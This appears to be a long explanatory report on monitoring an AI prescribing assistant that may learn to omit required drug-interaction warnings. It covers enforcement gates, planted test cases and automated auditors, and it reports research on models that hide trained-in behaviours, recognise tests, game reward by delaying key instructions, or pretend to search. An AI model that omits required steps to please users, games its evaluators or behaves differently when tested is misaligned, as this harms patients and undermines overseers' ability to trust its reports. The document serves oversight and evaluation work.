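The tests used the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, where the booking software carries out any well-formed change, even if the company's rules forbid it. Without gates, 78% of the failures left wrong data with no error message. With gates, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds showed almost the same gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, though nobody repeated that test.

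One gate enforces a version of "no order before the check" by stopping an agent from changing a record it hasn't read. In an audit, it blocked 90 changes, 70 of which the reference solution also avoided. The cancellation gate was right all 161 times, while the baggage gate was right in only 2 of 42. Reddy and colleagues credit nearly all the improvement to the cancellation gate. They also found that gates brought no improvement in τ²-bench's retail tasks, where the shop's software already rejects most forbidden changes. A hospital that controls its ordering software could likewise build the rule into it.

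Gates of this kind can't enforce an "eventually" rule, because they act only when the agent tries to do something. MENTOR solves this by treating the end of the task as an action. An agent must call "done" to finish, and MENTOR blocks that call while any *open duty* remains, meaning a requirement that the case has activated and the agent hasn't yet fulfilled. If the hospital's assistant tried to close a case without showing the warning, MENTOR would block it and suggest the call that displays the warning.

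MENTOR is set up once for each manual. A language model first translates the manual into temporal rules and limits on the values an agent may enter. Software then converts the temporal rules into a map of every situation a case can reach. At each point, the map marks which calls would make a violation unavoidable and which would help fulfil an open duty. During a case, MENTOR follows the agent through the map, blocking the calls that would lead to a violation and recommending those that would help fulfil a duty. Anand and colleagues ran each task five times and counted how often all five runs succeeded.

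| Agent and setting | Without MENTOR | With MENTOR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, airline | 34% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, retail | 21% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, airline | 55% | 64% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, retail | 23% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights), healthcare | 0% | 85% |
| Qwen3.6 (27 billion weights), healthcare | 87% | 92% |

The improvement is large for some agents and small for others, and most retail tasks still fail at least once in five runs. MENTOR also stops refusing the "done" call after a set number of calls (25 in the airline and retail tests), so an agent that keeps trying can finish with a duty still unmet. A hospital should pass such a case to a person instead. MENTOR controls only tool calls, not what the agent writes to people, so the hospital would have to deliver the warning through a tool call that displays a fixed screen rather than in a chat message.

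Enforcement can hide a learned omission as well as correct it. If the assistant starts omitting 400 warnings a week and a gate restores them all, the performance rate stays at 100%. The hospital should also log and chart the weekly number of warnings the gate restores, which would rise by 400.

### What enforcement costs

The first drawback is having to translate the protocol into rules. MENTOR uses one language model to write the rules and another to write test traces and label them as compliant or not, and the two models revise their work until they agree. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that this agreement doesn't prove the rules are complete. If both models miss a sentence in the manual, MENTOR will never enforce it or report a breach of it.

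Success depends heavily on how well the translator model writes the rules. On tasks such as installing software, Qwen3 succeeded in all three runs 64% of the time with rules written by Claude Opus 5, but only 34% of the time with rules written by Claude Sonnet. The model that labels free text during a case can matter even more. In one setting, using Qwen3 instead of GPT-4.1 as the labeler cut the same success rate from 80% to 5%, although it made no difference in the retail tasks. Elkoussy and Perez say that experts would have to write the rules in real deployments, and that their study did not examine the mistakes experts make.

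Blocked agents can also get stuck. Anand and colleagues tested an older system, AgentSpec, on a task in which a customer asks for a business-class seat that the rules don't allow. AgentSpec blocked the request in 13 of 20 runs without suggesting an alternative, and in five runs the agent booked no flight. Another system, DynaGuard, uses a language model as a judge. In one run, the judge misread the manual and blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups.

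How the system responds to a violation therefore matters as much as the rule. Elkoussy and Perez found that blocking a call with a warning, but allowing it if the agent repeated it, improved compliance for five of the seven models and raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 0.596 to 0.867. When the system instead ended the run after repeated violations, that model's score fell to 0.530. A short explanation also helps. When Dubey returned failed runs to an earlier step, trying again without an explanation recovered 16% of them, while naming the failed check recovered 45%.

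Stopping an agent halfway can itself be dangerous. Elkoussy and Perez warn that it may leave a system in an inconsistent state. In the hospital, an assistant might cancel a patient's old drug and then be unable to order the replacement, leaving the patient with neither.

Rules also omit exceptions that nobody foresaw. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* describes a customer who pays a registration fee and then cancels. One rule requires a ticket to be issued after payment, and another forbids issuing one after cancellation. No later event can satisfy both rules, so a monitor that considers them together can report the conflict at once. The hospital would have the same problem if one rule required it to notify the family doctor of every order and another forbade it to contact a doctor whom the patient had asked it not to involve.

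The usual remedy is to write the exception into the rule:

**G**(trigger(*x*) → **F**(warn(*x*) ∨ waive(*x*)))

Here ∨ means "or", so a waiver also fulfils the duty. A doctor treating a cardiac arrest could then order a listed drug without waiting for the warning. But if the assistant can issue waivers itself, it can learn to use them whenever a prescriber seems impatient. Only a person should be able to grant a waiver, and the hospital should count waivers separately from completed warnings.

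Finally, restoring 400 omitted warnings a week also brings back interruptions for users and the alert fatigue they cause. A gate can force the assistant to show a warning, but it can't make a prescriber read it. The agents that Elkoussy and Perez tested rarely repeated a call after a warning, even though repeating it would have worked, but prescribers in the invented hospital go ahead after 94% of warnings.

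The hospital could record how long each warning stays on the screen before the prescriber confirms it. A confirmation after half a second almost certainly means that the prescriber didn't read the warning, but a long delay doesn't prove that they did. Requiring a typed reason would give better evidence, but it would take more of the prescriber's time, and prescribers might just type a full stop.

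## Planted cases and comparisons between versions

Counting live orders reveals an omission only after some patients have gone without the warning. The hospital can look for it earlier by testing each new version of the assistant on a *fixed case set*, planted cases that definitely require the step. In one case, a fictional patient already takes an antibiotic, and a prescriber orders a listed drug that interacts with it. If the assistant accepts the order without a warning, it has clearly omitted the step.

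The hospital should keep the original version of the assistant and rerun it on the same cases every time. Suppose the original scored 98% in January and 90% in June. Its weights haven't changed, so unless the drop is due to chance, it must come from something outside the model, such as the drug database, the prompt or the software that scores the responses. If only the new version's score drops, the cause is probably the new version itself.

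Old medical records are a poor source of correct answers for such tests. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, used language models to compare 98 clinicians' notes with transcripts of the same consultations, and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. They then tried to make test notes with one fact completely removed, but only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact remained elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. A pharmacist should therefore confirm that each planted case calls for the warning.

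The set also needs some cases where no warning is due, because otherwise an assistant that warned about every order would score 100%. The vendor must keep all the cases out of the training data, or the assistant may learn to handle only those cases.

### How many cases to plant

Suppose the original version performs the step in 98% of cases and the hospital wants to know if a new version has dropped to 90%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level. The number of cases for each version is

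(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.98 × 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.10) / (0.98 − 0.90)² ≈ 134.3

or 135 after rounding up. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Smaller drops require far more cases.

| New version's performance rate | Cases per version |
|---|---|
| 90% | 135 |
| 95% | 585 |
| 97% | about 3,800 |

This formula treats the two sets of results as independent. Since both versions face the same cases, the hospital can compare them case by case and may need fewer cases. If the new version fails every case that the original failed, plus another 8%, about 100 cases are enough. Six new failures with no improvements are statistically significant (p = 2 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.03).

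Adding cases helps more than running each case several times. If the assistant nearly always responds to a given case in the same way, running 45 cases three times gives little more information than running them once.

With a new version every five hours, the hospital would make about 33 comparisons a week, and a 5% significance level would produce frequent false alarms. It could instead raise an alarm when a version omits at least 10 of the 135 warnings. A version that still gives warnings 98% of the time when they are required would trigger a false alarm about once in 2,400 tests, or once every 70 weeks. If that rate had dropped to 90%, a test would trigger the alarm 88% of the time.

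### Two studies of medical disclaimers

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) reports tests of several generations of commercial models on a fixed set of medical cases. The set had 500 questions based on common internet searches, with 100 in each of five areas, such as mental health and drug interactions. It also had 1,500 images, split equally among mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin. The team submitted each case three times to every model between February and April 2025, so the years in the results are the models' release years.

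They searched the answers for phrases such as "I am an AI" and checked them by hand. An answer counted as having a disclaimer only if it stated that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. Advice to consult a doctor did not count.

By this measure, the share of answers to text questions that included a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 0.97% for 2025 models. For images, the published averages fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

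The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the mix of companies changed from year to year. Comparisons within one company are more convincing. On text questions, OpenAI's GPT-4 gave disclaimers 16.5% of the time and GPT-4.5 never did. On mammograms, the disclaimer rate fell from 11.7% for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o to 1.7% for the August version and 0% for the November version.

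The published 2025 average for images, 1.05%, doesn't match the results for individual models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers on images, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them on 3.1% of skin images and on no other images. But Gemini 2.0 Flash gave them on 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. A simple average over the four models is 10.4%, so the published figure may have a misplaced decimal point. If so, disclaimers on images roughly halved instead of almost disappearing. The 0.97% average for text does match the individual results.

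The averages also don't show how much the rates differed between subjects. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions, the subject most like the invented hospital's questions, so the rate there could hardly fall any further.

*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, 2026) reports a study from the Charité hospital in Berlin that seems to contradict these results. The researchers put 227 real patients' questions to four models in July 2025 and collected 908 answers. Of these, 97% advised consulting a professional, and fewer than 1% contained neither a disclaimer nor a referral.

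The two studies counted different things.

| What the answer contains | Sharma and colleagues | Reis's five-level scale |
|---|---|---|
| Neither a disclaimer nor a referral | No disclaimer | 1 |
| A statement that the model is not a doctor | Disclaimer | 2 |
| Advice to see a doctor if symptoms persist or get worse | No disclaimer | 3 |
| Advice to see a doctor | No disclaimer | 4 |
| Advice to seek care urgently | No disclaimer | 5 |

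Both studies tested Grok 3. Sharma and colleagues found no disclaimers in its answers, while Reis puts 89% of its answers at level 4 or 5. Both results can be correct, because nearly all of a model's answers can include advice to see a doctor without a disclaimer that the model isn't one.

Besides using a different definition, the Charité researchers kept only questions from people with undiagnosed symptoms who had not yet seen anyone about them. Such questions invite a referral more than a question about a laboratory result does. The researchers also used GPT-4o to grade the answers, and it agreed with doctors somewhat less than the doctors agreed with each other. The scale records only the highest level an answer reaches, so we can't tell from the published ratings how many answers also contained a disclaimer. The Charité study didn't measure change over time.

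How often models give disclaimers also varies with the type of task. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026), newer models gave health disclaimers in 82.8% of 250 text answers about back pain but in only 28% of 50 answers to tasks with images.

A hospital can avoid much of this confusion because its rule defines the step. It should write down what counts as a warning before it compares any versions, and save every response in full. Suppose its software detects warnings by looking for the word "interaction", and a new version of the assistant writes "do not give these two drugs together" instead. The measured warning rate would fall to zero even though prescribers still got the warning. With the full responses, the hospital can correct the definition and rescore every version.

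Morton reports in *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams* that, according to the researchers, no consistent, enforceable regulation had governed the disclaimers across jurisdictions. The disclaimers were therefore not a required step, and on this evidence their decline was not a learned omission. Sharma and colleagues could not determine why the disclaimers declined, because the companies don't disclose how their models' safety features work. Models that interpreted images more accurately tended to give fewer disclaimers, but that correlation doesn't establish a cause.

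### The same case with different users

An assistant may pass every planted case and still omit warnings for particular users, much as the chatbot in the simulation gave harmful advice to only 2% of its users. The hospital can test for this by presenting a case twice, with the same patient, drug and time of day but a different user history. In one copy the prescriber has heeded the last ten warnings, and in the other the prescriber has dismissed them.

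Suppose the hospital runs 100 such pairs. The assistant warns both prescribers in 88 pairs, only the one who heeds warnings in 10, and only the one who dismisses them in 2. The performance rates are 98% for the prescriber who heeds warnings and 90% for the one who dismisses them. The 88 pairs with the same result provide no evidence of different treatment, so the test compares the 10 with the 2. If the histories made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

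The hospital can vary one detail at a time. If omissions become more common as the number of past dismissals rises from one to three to ten, the history is probably influencing the assistant. If omissions vary with the prescriber's name or specialty, the assistant may be using that as a cue instead. Running the same history twice shows how much the responses vary by chance.

An investigator who doesn't know which users to compare can easily miss this kind of behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models with hidden behaviours for auditors to find. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic but treated everyone else normally. An auditing agent that could only chat with the model rarely discovered this. With a tool that made the model write users' messages, the agent discovered it in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.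 The model wrote messages in which users claimed to work at Anthropic, so the agent could test for that.

A fictional history may also leave out the cue that triggers an omission. A new test account has no stored memory, so testing with one can't reveal an omission caused by a saved note that a certain doctor needs no interaction warnings. The hospital should copy real accounts, including their memory and settings, into a separate test system and run planted cases there. The copies need the same privacy protection as the originals. The test system must not send orders to the pharmacy, write to anyone's real memory or feed the results back into training.

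With 50 prescribers, the hospital could run three planted cases on a copy of each account, for a total of 150. If an assistant normally gives the warning 98% of the time, the chance that it would omit all three warnings for a given prescriber is about eight in a million. Testing ten random accounts would have only a 20% chance of including the one prescriber whose warnings had stopped.

Sharma and colleagues leave several of these questions for future work: whether memory of a user's past messages, the user's occupation or their apparent expertise reduces safety messages, and whether a chatbot behaves differently on its website than through its API, the interface for software developers. Both disclaimer studies used only the API.

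### Why open-ended audits miss absences

An auditor checking a response for errors can point to a false statement but not to a missing warning. Fox and colleagues measured the difference by showing language-model judges a consultation transcript and two versions of the clinical note, one correct and one with a single flaw. They scored each judge on how often it gave the flawed note the lower mark, so guessing would score 0.5. Eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the flaw was added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission.

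A deployed judge has only one note to examine. When tested this way, the judge that had done best on omissions flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Better wording and repeated votes didn't make detection usable. All eight designs used one family of GPT models and answered without extended reasoning. A judge from Google's Gemini family, whose reasoning could not be turned off, did better, flagging about 20% of the notes with omissions and at most 3.6% of the complete ones.

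Judges improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One such method caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions, with false alarms on 2.7% of complete notes. Another caught 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2%. Both still missed most omissions, especially when the missing fact was restated elsewhere in the note. The researchers have a commercial interest, since their company runs one of the other judges in the comparison.

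The problem also occurs outside medicine and in short lists. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), GPT-5.1 reviewed answer lists drawn from 15 candidate words, using a rule that determined whether each word belonged. It caught wrongly included words at a rate 0.28 above chance, but found missing words at a rate only 0.04 above chance.

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, found the same weakness even when models had the complete original beside the shortened copy. They suggest that it arises because the attention mechanism, which language models use to relate parts of a text to one another, has nothing to attend to in a gap. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised performance by 35.7% on average. The scores are from 2025 models, but the remedy is easy to adapt. The hospital's ordering software could write "no warning displayed" in the trace of every order placed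 without a warning, so that reviewers could look for that entry.

An auditor who checks for a required step has an easier task, since the rule already names what to look for.

### Automated auditors

Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 as an open-source tool for testing models' behaviour. One language model, the auditor, simulates a scenario and talks to the model under test, and another judges the transcript for misaligned behaviour. Petri covers a wide range of behaviours, while its companion tool, Bloom, examines one chosen behaviour in depth. The third version of Petri works with Bloom. Anthropic has handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that evaluates AI.

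AuditBench gives some idea of how well such auditing works. It contains 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. An auditing agent investigates a model and makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Giving it summaries of Petri transcripts reduced this to 30.9%, partly because it pursued ideas from the summaries and explored less on its own. With the best tool, which used a second model to generate many varied text openings for the audited model to continue, the rate was 58.0%.

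These rates may be too optimistic for learned omissions, because nearly all of the 14 behaviours are things a model does, such as flattering users or inventing citations. The closest to an omission is withholding information when users might harm animals. The chat-only agent detected this in 60 of 64 runs, but the model also strongly favours animal welfare, which an auditor could notice. Sheshadri and colleagues used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator, and a stronger one might do better.

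Petri's default scenarios matched many of the hidden behaviours poorly because they mostly involve opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, users can supply their own scenarios and dimensions for the judge to score. The hospital could write a scenario in which an increasingly impatient prescriber orders a listed drug, and have the judge score whether a clear warning came before the order went through. The auditor would then vary the drug, the patient and the prescriber's complaints, and might find that the warning is missing in a combination nobody had planted.

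### Comparing two versions directly

*Model diffing* tools search for differences between two models without the user specifying what to look for. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. A language model described how each pair of responses differed, and software grouped similar descriptions into general claims. A judge then tested the claims on 500 new prompts.

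The tool compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found changes that Google had not documented. For example, the share of responses with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

Comparing versions makes omissions easier to find because, if the old version gives a warning and the new one doesn't, the old response shows what is missing. In another comparison, the tool detected that a retrained model's average response had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68.

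But the tool can find a change only if the prompts trigger it. Researchers had trained one of the models to assume that its user was female, and the tool missed this because the assumption never showed in the responses to those prompts. If only one of 1,000 prompts contained an order for a listed drug, a lost warning would appear only once, which isn't enough to form a pattern. The hospital should instead run the tool on its planted cases. It might also find changes there that the scoring rule ignores, such as a vaguer warning.

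Kempf and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation can't measure how many real differences a tool misses, and say that such tools haven't been tested enough to serve as safety audits on their own. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares the internal representations of two models instead of their responses, which might reveal a change that no prompt has triggered. This comparison requires access to the models' weights, which a hospital using a vendor's model usually lacks.

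### Tests that the model recognises

A planted case is less informative if the assistant can distinguish it from a real one, even if the assistant has no intent to deceive. For example, an assistant that has learned to omit warnings during a busy clinic may still give them in a tidy case with a patient named "Test", because the case lacks the cues that prompt the omission.

Models can easily recognise conventional tests. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each kind of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. When the model wasn't asked, its reasoning mentioned being tested much less often, in 1.2% of cases in one group of alignment tests, 26.8% in another, and 0.018% in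 real use.

More realistic materials make an audit harder to distinguish from real use. Anthropic gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code, which raised the rate at which a judge mistook the audit for real use from 4.6% to 32.8%. In that experiment, the tested model cheated about as often as it had without these materials.

Another approach is to replay real cases. Williams and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations, stopped each one after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these replays as tests, about the same as for real conversations. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of disallowed content later changed by at least half. The replays correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts.

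The hospital could replay last week's 1,000 orders through a new version, stopping each case at the point where the warning is due. These cases would include the hospital's real drugs and prescribers. If the replay also restored each prescriber's stored memory, it could reveal omissions specific to particular prescribers. Planted cases would still be necessary for rare drugs, because a drug that prescribers order four times a week would take about 34 weeks to supply 135 cases.

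A replay covers only the next reply, so it can't show what the assistant does later in the case or how prescribers adapt to the new version. It also depends on reproducing the surrounding software. OpenAI's largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 involved the model using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute this mainly to differences between the replay system and the live one. In the hospital, the replayed assistant would need the results that the pharmacy database gave at the time, and it must not be able to place a live order.

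A hospital can't assume that its vendor's replays cover its own use. OpenAI's main analysis left out business accounts, API use, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. It also tracked disallowed content and misaligned actions, so someone would have to add a check for missing warnings. OpenAI notes that outside evaluators generally can't see private conversations. When Williams and colleagues used a public collection of older chats instead, their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

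The hospital can also compare its test results with the performance rate from the pharmacy's records. If a version gives the warning in 98% of planted cases but only 60% of live orders, the planted cases lack some feature of live orders that affects whether it gives the warning, and the hospital should replay some of the orders that had no warning.

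## Telling a learned omission from other causes

Replaying orders can show where an assistant omits a warning, but not why it started to. Hospital alerts have stopped appearing for years at a time without any learning involved, so a missing warning is only weak evidence that the assistant learned to omit it because users disliked it.

### Alerts that fell silent without learning

Wright and colleagues (2016) documented two cases at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston and traced their causes. In one, an alert reminded clinicians to order a yearly thyroid test for patients who had taken amiodarone for at least a year, because the drug often disturbs the thyroid. In November 2009, the software's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert's rule. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code and their alerts continued, while patients who started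 later got none. Because the alert applied only after a year of treatment, the number of alerts didn't change at first, then fell slowly as new patients replaced old ones.

The fault lasted more than three years. Wright discovered it by chance in February 2013, when the alert failed to appear during a demonstration of the software, and staff fixed it the next day. The team estimates that the alert failed to fire in 9,774 (29%) of the 33,293 cases in that period when it should have.

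A system that was gradually learning to drop an unpopular alert could produce a very similar decline. Here, though, whether patients lost the alert depended on whether they started the drug before or after November 2009. Clinicians' dislike of the alert would hardly have divided patients that way, which points to another cause.

The other alert reminded clinicians to order lead tests for two-year-olds. Massachusetts law requires regular lead testing of children, so this alert was close to a required step. After the amiodarone discovery, the team graphed the history of all 201 active alerts, and this one stood out immediately. It abruptly began firing less often in 2009, then stopped, and resumed in 2011. Over 850 days, it failed to fire an estimated 176,708 times, or about 208 times a day, although one child could account for several of these. Similar alerts for children aged one, three and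 four kept firing normally.

Finding the cause was much harder. The staff's change log had no entry for this rule since 2006. An automatic audit log listed edits at about the right times, but a software fault made it impossible to reconstruct their order. The team finally restored backup tapes from before and after the alert stopped, which showed that someone had added conditions about the patient's sex and smoking status without choosing any values. The software treated the empty conditions as false. Someone later removed them, again without recording it. The team suspects, but could not confirm, that a staff member had meant to edit a different rule.

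Users are much quicker to report too many alerts than too few. When a software upgrade at the same hospital caused a flood of reminders, including a suggested mammogram for a healthy two-month-old boy, many users reported it at once.

Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospitals' clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 (93%) had seen at least one malfunction in their alerts or similar tools, and about two-thirds saw one at least every year. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users' reports, while only six had found any by reviewing data on how the tools performed. The respondents were volunteers from a mailing list, so we can't tell from the survey how common malfunctions are nationally.

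In 2018, *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, by Wright, Ai and colleagues, classified a larger collection of 68 cases from 14 American sites. In 18 of them, an alert failed to fire. The most common causes across all 68 were mistakes in building a rule (14 cases), mistakes in designing it (11), new codes that the rule didn't include (10) and defects in the record software (10). At one hospital, doctors switched to a new brand of the epilepsy drug carbamazepine, which the rule for monitoring the drug didn't list. At another, a connection to an outside service failed for four days. The alerts that depended on it fell from more than 1,000 a day to none, and nobody complained.

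This classification does not include learning from users as a cause. The alerts followed rules that people had written, so its absence is poor evidence that learned omissions are rare. It is still a good reason to look for a changed code or an edited rule before blaming an assistant's training. In 37 of the 68 cases, the alert had been faulty since it was introduced, so a hospital should also check whether the missing warning ever worked.

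### Drift in patients, data and risk scores

An alert that depends on a risk score can also stop even if nobody has edited anything. Suppose the invented hospital requires its assistant to notify a nurse whenever a model puts a patient's risk of sepsis above 10%. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes three ways the data behind such a model can drift. The patients may change, for example by becoming younger. The disease may become more or less common. Or the relationship between patients' characteristics and the disease may change, as when a new guideline gives a different diagnosis to patients with the same test results.

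Drift often damages a model's *calibration*, the match between predicted and actual risk. If a model is well calibrated, about 10% of the patients it scores at 10% will develop sepsis. A model can lose calibration and still rank patients well, so a hospital that tests only the ranking may miss the problem.

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four models in clinical use for 18 to 24 months, during which neither the models nor their alert thresholds changed. In the first six months, the AUC of the model that predicted sepsis fell only from 0.80 to 0.79, but its calibration slope fell from 0.99 to 0.86, and later to 0.69. The ideal slope is 1, and a lower slope means that the predictions are too extreme. Calibration declined most when more inputs were missing, arrived late or became unavailable. In the sepsis model and another acute-care model, the missing inputs were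 often recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and forms that staff had not yet completed. The decline had no clear association with how often clinicians overrode the sepsis alerts.

Kopanitsa doesn't report whether the models produced fewer alerts, but missing data could have that effect. Suppose a patient's true risk is 12%, and the software fills in a normal value for a late blood test, which halves the odds of sepsis in the model. The predicted risk drops to 6.4%, and the nurse gets no notification. If the hospital defines the trigger as a score above 10%, the performance rate stays at 100% because this patient is no longer counted. A tally of patients who developed sepsis without a notification would reveal the missed alerts.

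Omissions caused by late data can look very much like learned ones. Busy wards may enter data late and also dismiss more alerts. Notifications would then disappear mainly on the wards that dismissed them most, even though the model had learned nothing from the dismissals.

A threshold based on rank, unlike a fixed probability threshold, flags the same share of patients even when the outcome becomes rarer. The US veterans' health system uses a score that predicts hospitalisation or death within 90 days, and often treats the top 10% of patients as high-risk. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, found that the share of all patients with one of these outcomes fell from 3.8% to 3.0% over four years. Among the top 10%, it fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. With a fixed probability threshold and a well-calibrated model, the system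 would probably have flagged fewer patients as the outcomes became rarer, which would have been appropriate.

Kolla and colleagues also identified inputs that had changed substantially or had a large effect on the score, but retraining the model without them didn't reduce the drift. It is therefore reasonable to suspect an input that changes at the same time as an alert's performance, but that input may not be the cause.

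### Updates, prompts and long conversations

Language-model assistants can stop performing a required step for several other reasons. A supplier may update the underlying model for reasons unrelated to the deployer's users. In a study cited by Guan and colleagues, GPT-4 gave a different answer to 25.5% of radiology exam questions when researchers repeated them several months later. Some of that may have been random variation, but a deployer can't assume that a model with the same name will behave the same way. Outsiders may never learn why a model's behavior changed, as with the decline in medical disclaimers.

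Retraining can also cause *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a model loses something it learned earlier as it learns from new data. If the hospital's vendor retrained the assistant mostly on common drugs, the assistant might stop giving the warning for a rare one, even if prescribers had never dismissed that warning. Catastrophic forgetting is particularly easy to confuse with a learned omission because the new data may consist of user reactions.

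Harmful training signals can also come from sources other than users. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) points out that a team may choose prompts or train a model using another model's scores. If the scoring model overlooks missing instructions, the team can select a version that omits them. The paper cites a study of clinical consultations in which the reward added up points for separate items. The trained model could delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and make up the points with extra advice.

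An edited prompt can also remove a step. If user complaints led to the edit, they are part of the explanation, but retraining the model won't restore the step.

Conversation length may also matter. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, found that as conversations grew longer, models mostly kept including required items, such as an incident number, but some broke prohibitions more often, such as a ban on bullet points. The hospital can check whether conversation length affects its warnings by giving the assistant the same order at the start of a new conversation and late in a long one.

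### When the judge changes

The measured rate can fall even when the assistant hasn't changed. If the hospital uses a language model to judge whether each warning is clear, updating that model or changing its instructions can shift the rate overnight. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of three commercial tools that write medical notes, in which changing only the judge's instruction raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

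Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes a way to separate the two. Before monitoring begins, people score a set of examples, called *anchors*. The current judge then rescores a randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals. The anchors and their human scores never change, so a lasting shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones must come from a change in the judge.

Li uses a running bet to decide when the gap has shifted. The monitor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the judge has become harsher. Each new score multiplies the stake by some factor. If the judge hasn't changed, that factor averages 1, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40, however long the monitoring lasts. A second bet checks whether the judge has become more lenient, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 5% for a single scoring criterion. By contrast, repeating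 an ordinary significance test after every score caused false alarms in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

A separate monitor tracks the assistant's own scores. If both this monitor and the anchor monitor raise an alarm, Li attributes the alarms to the judge, unless the anchor alarm comes more than a set number of cases after the assistant alarm. With a limit of 300 cases and an assistant alarm at case 5,000, Li would attribute the alarms to the judge if the anchor alarm came at case 5,200 and to the assistant if it came at case 5,400.

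Li tested this on two real changes. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the method correctly identified a change of judge in all 60 runs. When the judge received a stricter prompt, the method was right in 110 of 120 runs with the 300-case limit.

The rule can miss a change in the assistant that coincides with a change in the judge, so the hospital should restore the old judge if it can and rescore the recent cases. Abou Mrad and colleagues add that fixed examples can't establish whether a judge is reliable on new kinds of cases, so clinicians should also review some fresh cases. A count of warnings displayed by the ordering software avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on a judge.

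### Tests that separate the causes

The easiest test is to compare the date of the drop with a log of every change to the model, prompt, memory, alert rules, drug codes and judge. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* recommends that each release have a locked model version and a record of the data and software used to build it. If the vendor releases one version a month, a drop that starts within a day of a release is some evidence that the release caused it, since only about one drop in ten would start that close to a release by chance. If the vendor releases a version every five hours, every drop starts close to a release, so the date is very weak evidence. The test can also miss a cause. In the Brigham cases, the amiodarone alert declined long after the code changed, and the log for the lead alert was incomplete.

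*Rollback* is a stronger test, in which the hospital restores the earlier version of one component, leaves everything else alone and reruns the same cases. If restoring the old prompt brings the warnings back, the new prompt removed them. If restoring the old weights brings them back, the change in weights removed them, but the test doesn't show whether that change came from user reactions, forgetting or something else in training.

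To distinguish between these, the vendor can *retrain without the feedback signal*, repeating the update from the old version but leaving out users' reactions. Han and colleagues made a similar comparison when they trained versions of a Meta chatbot that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. The vendor should train each version several times, because training involves chance. It should also use conversations from before the warnings disappeared, because the model may copy the omission from later ones.

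It also helps to train a version of the model with the reactions shuffled randomly among the cases. This version gets the same amount of training on the same cases, but the dismissals are no longer tied to particular warnings. If it keeps giving the warnings and the version trained on the real reactions stops, forgetting is an unlikely explanation.

A *dose-response check* tests whether omissions increased most where users disliked the step most. The hospital has to measure dislike from before the warnings decreased, because users can't dismiss a warning that doesn't appear. It can compare drugs, prescribers or wards. A strong relationship is evidence that the assistant learned the omission but doesn't prove it, since busy wards could have both more dismissals and more missing data. Learning is still possible if the relationship is weak, because an assistant may generalise from one disliked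 warning to all the others.

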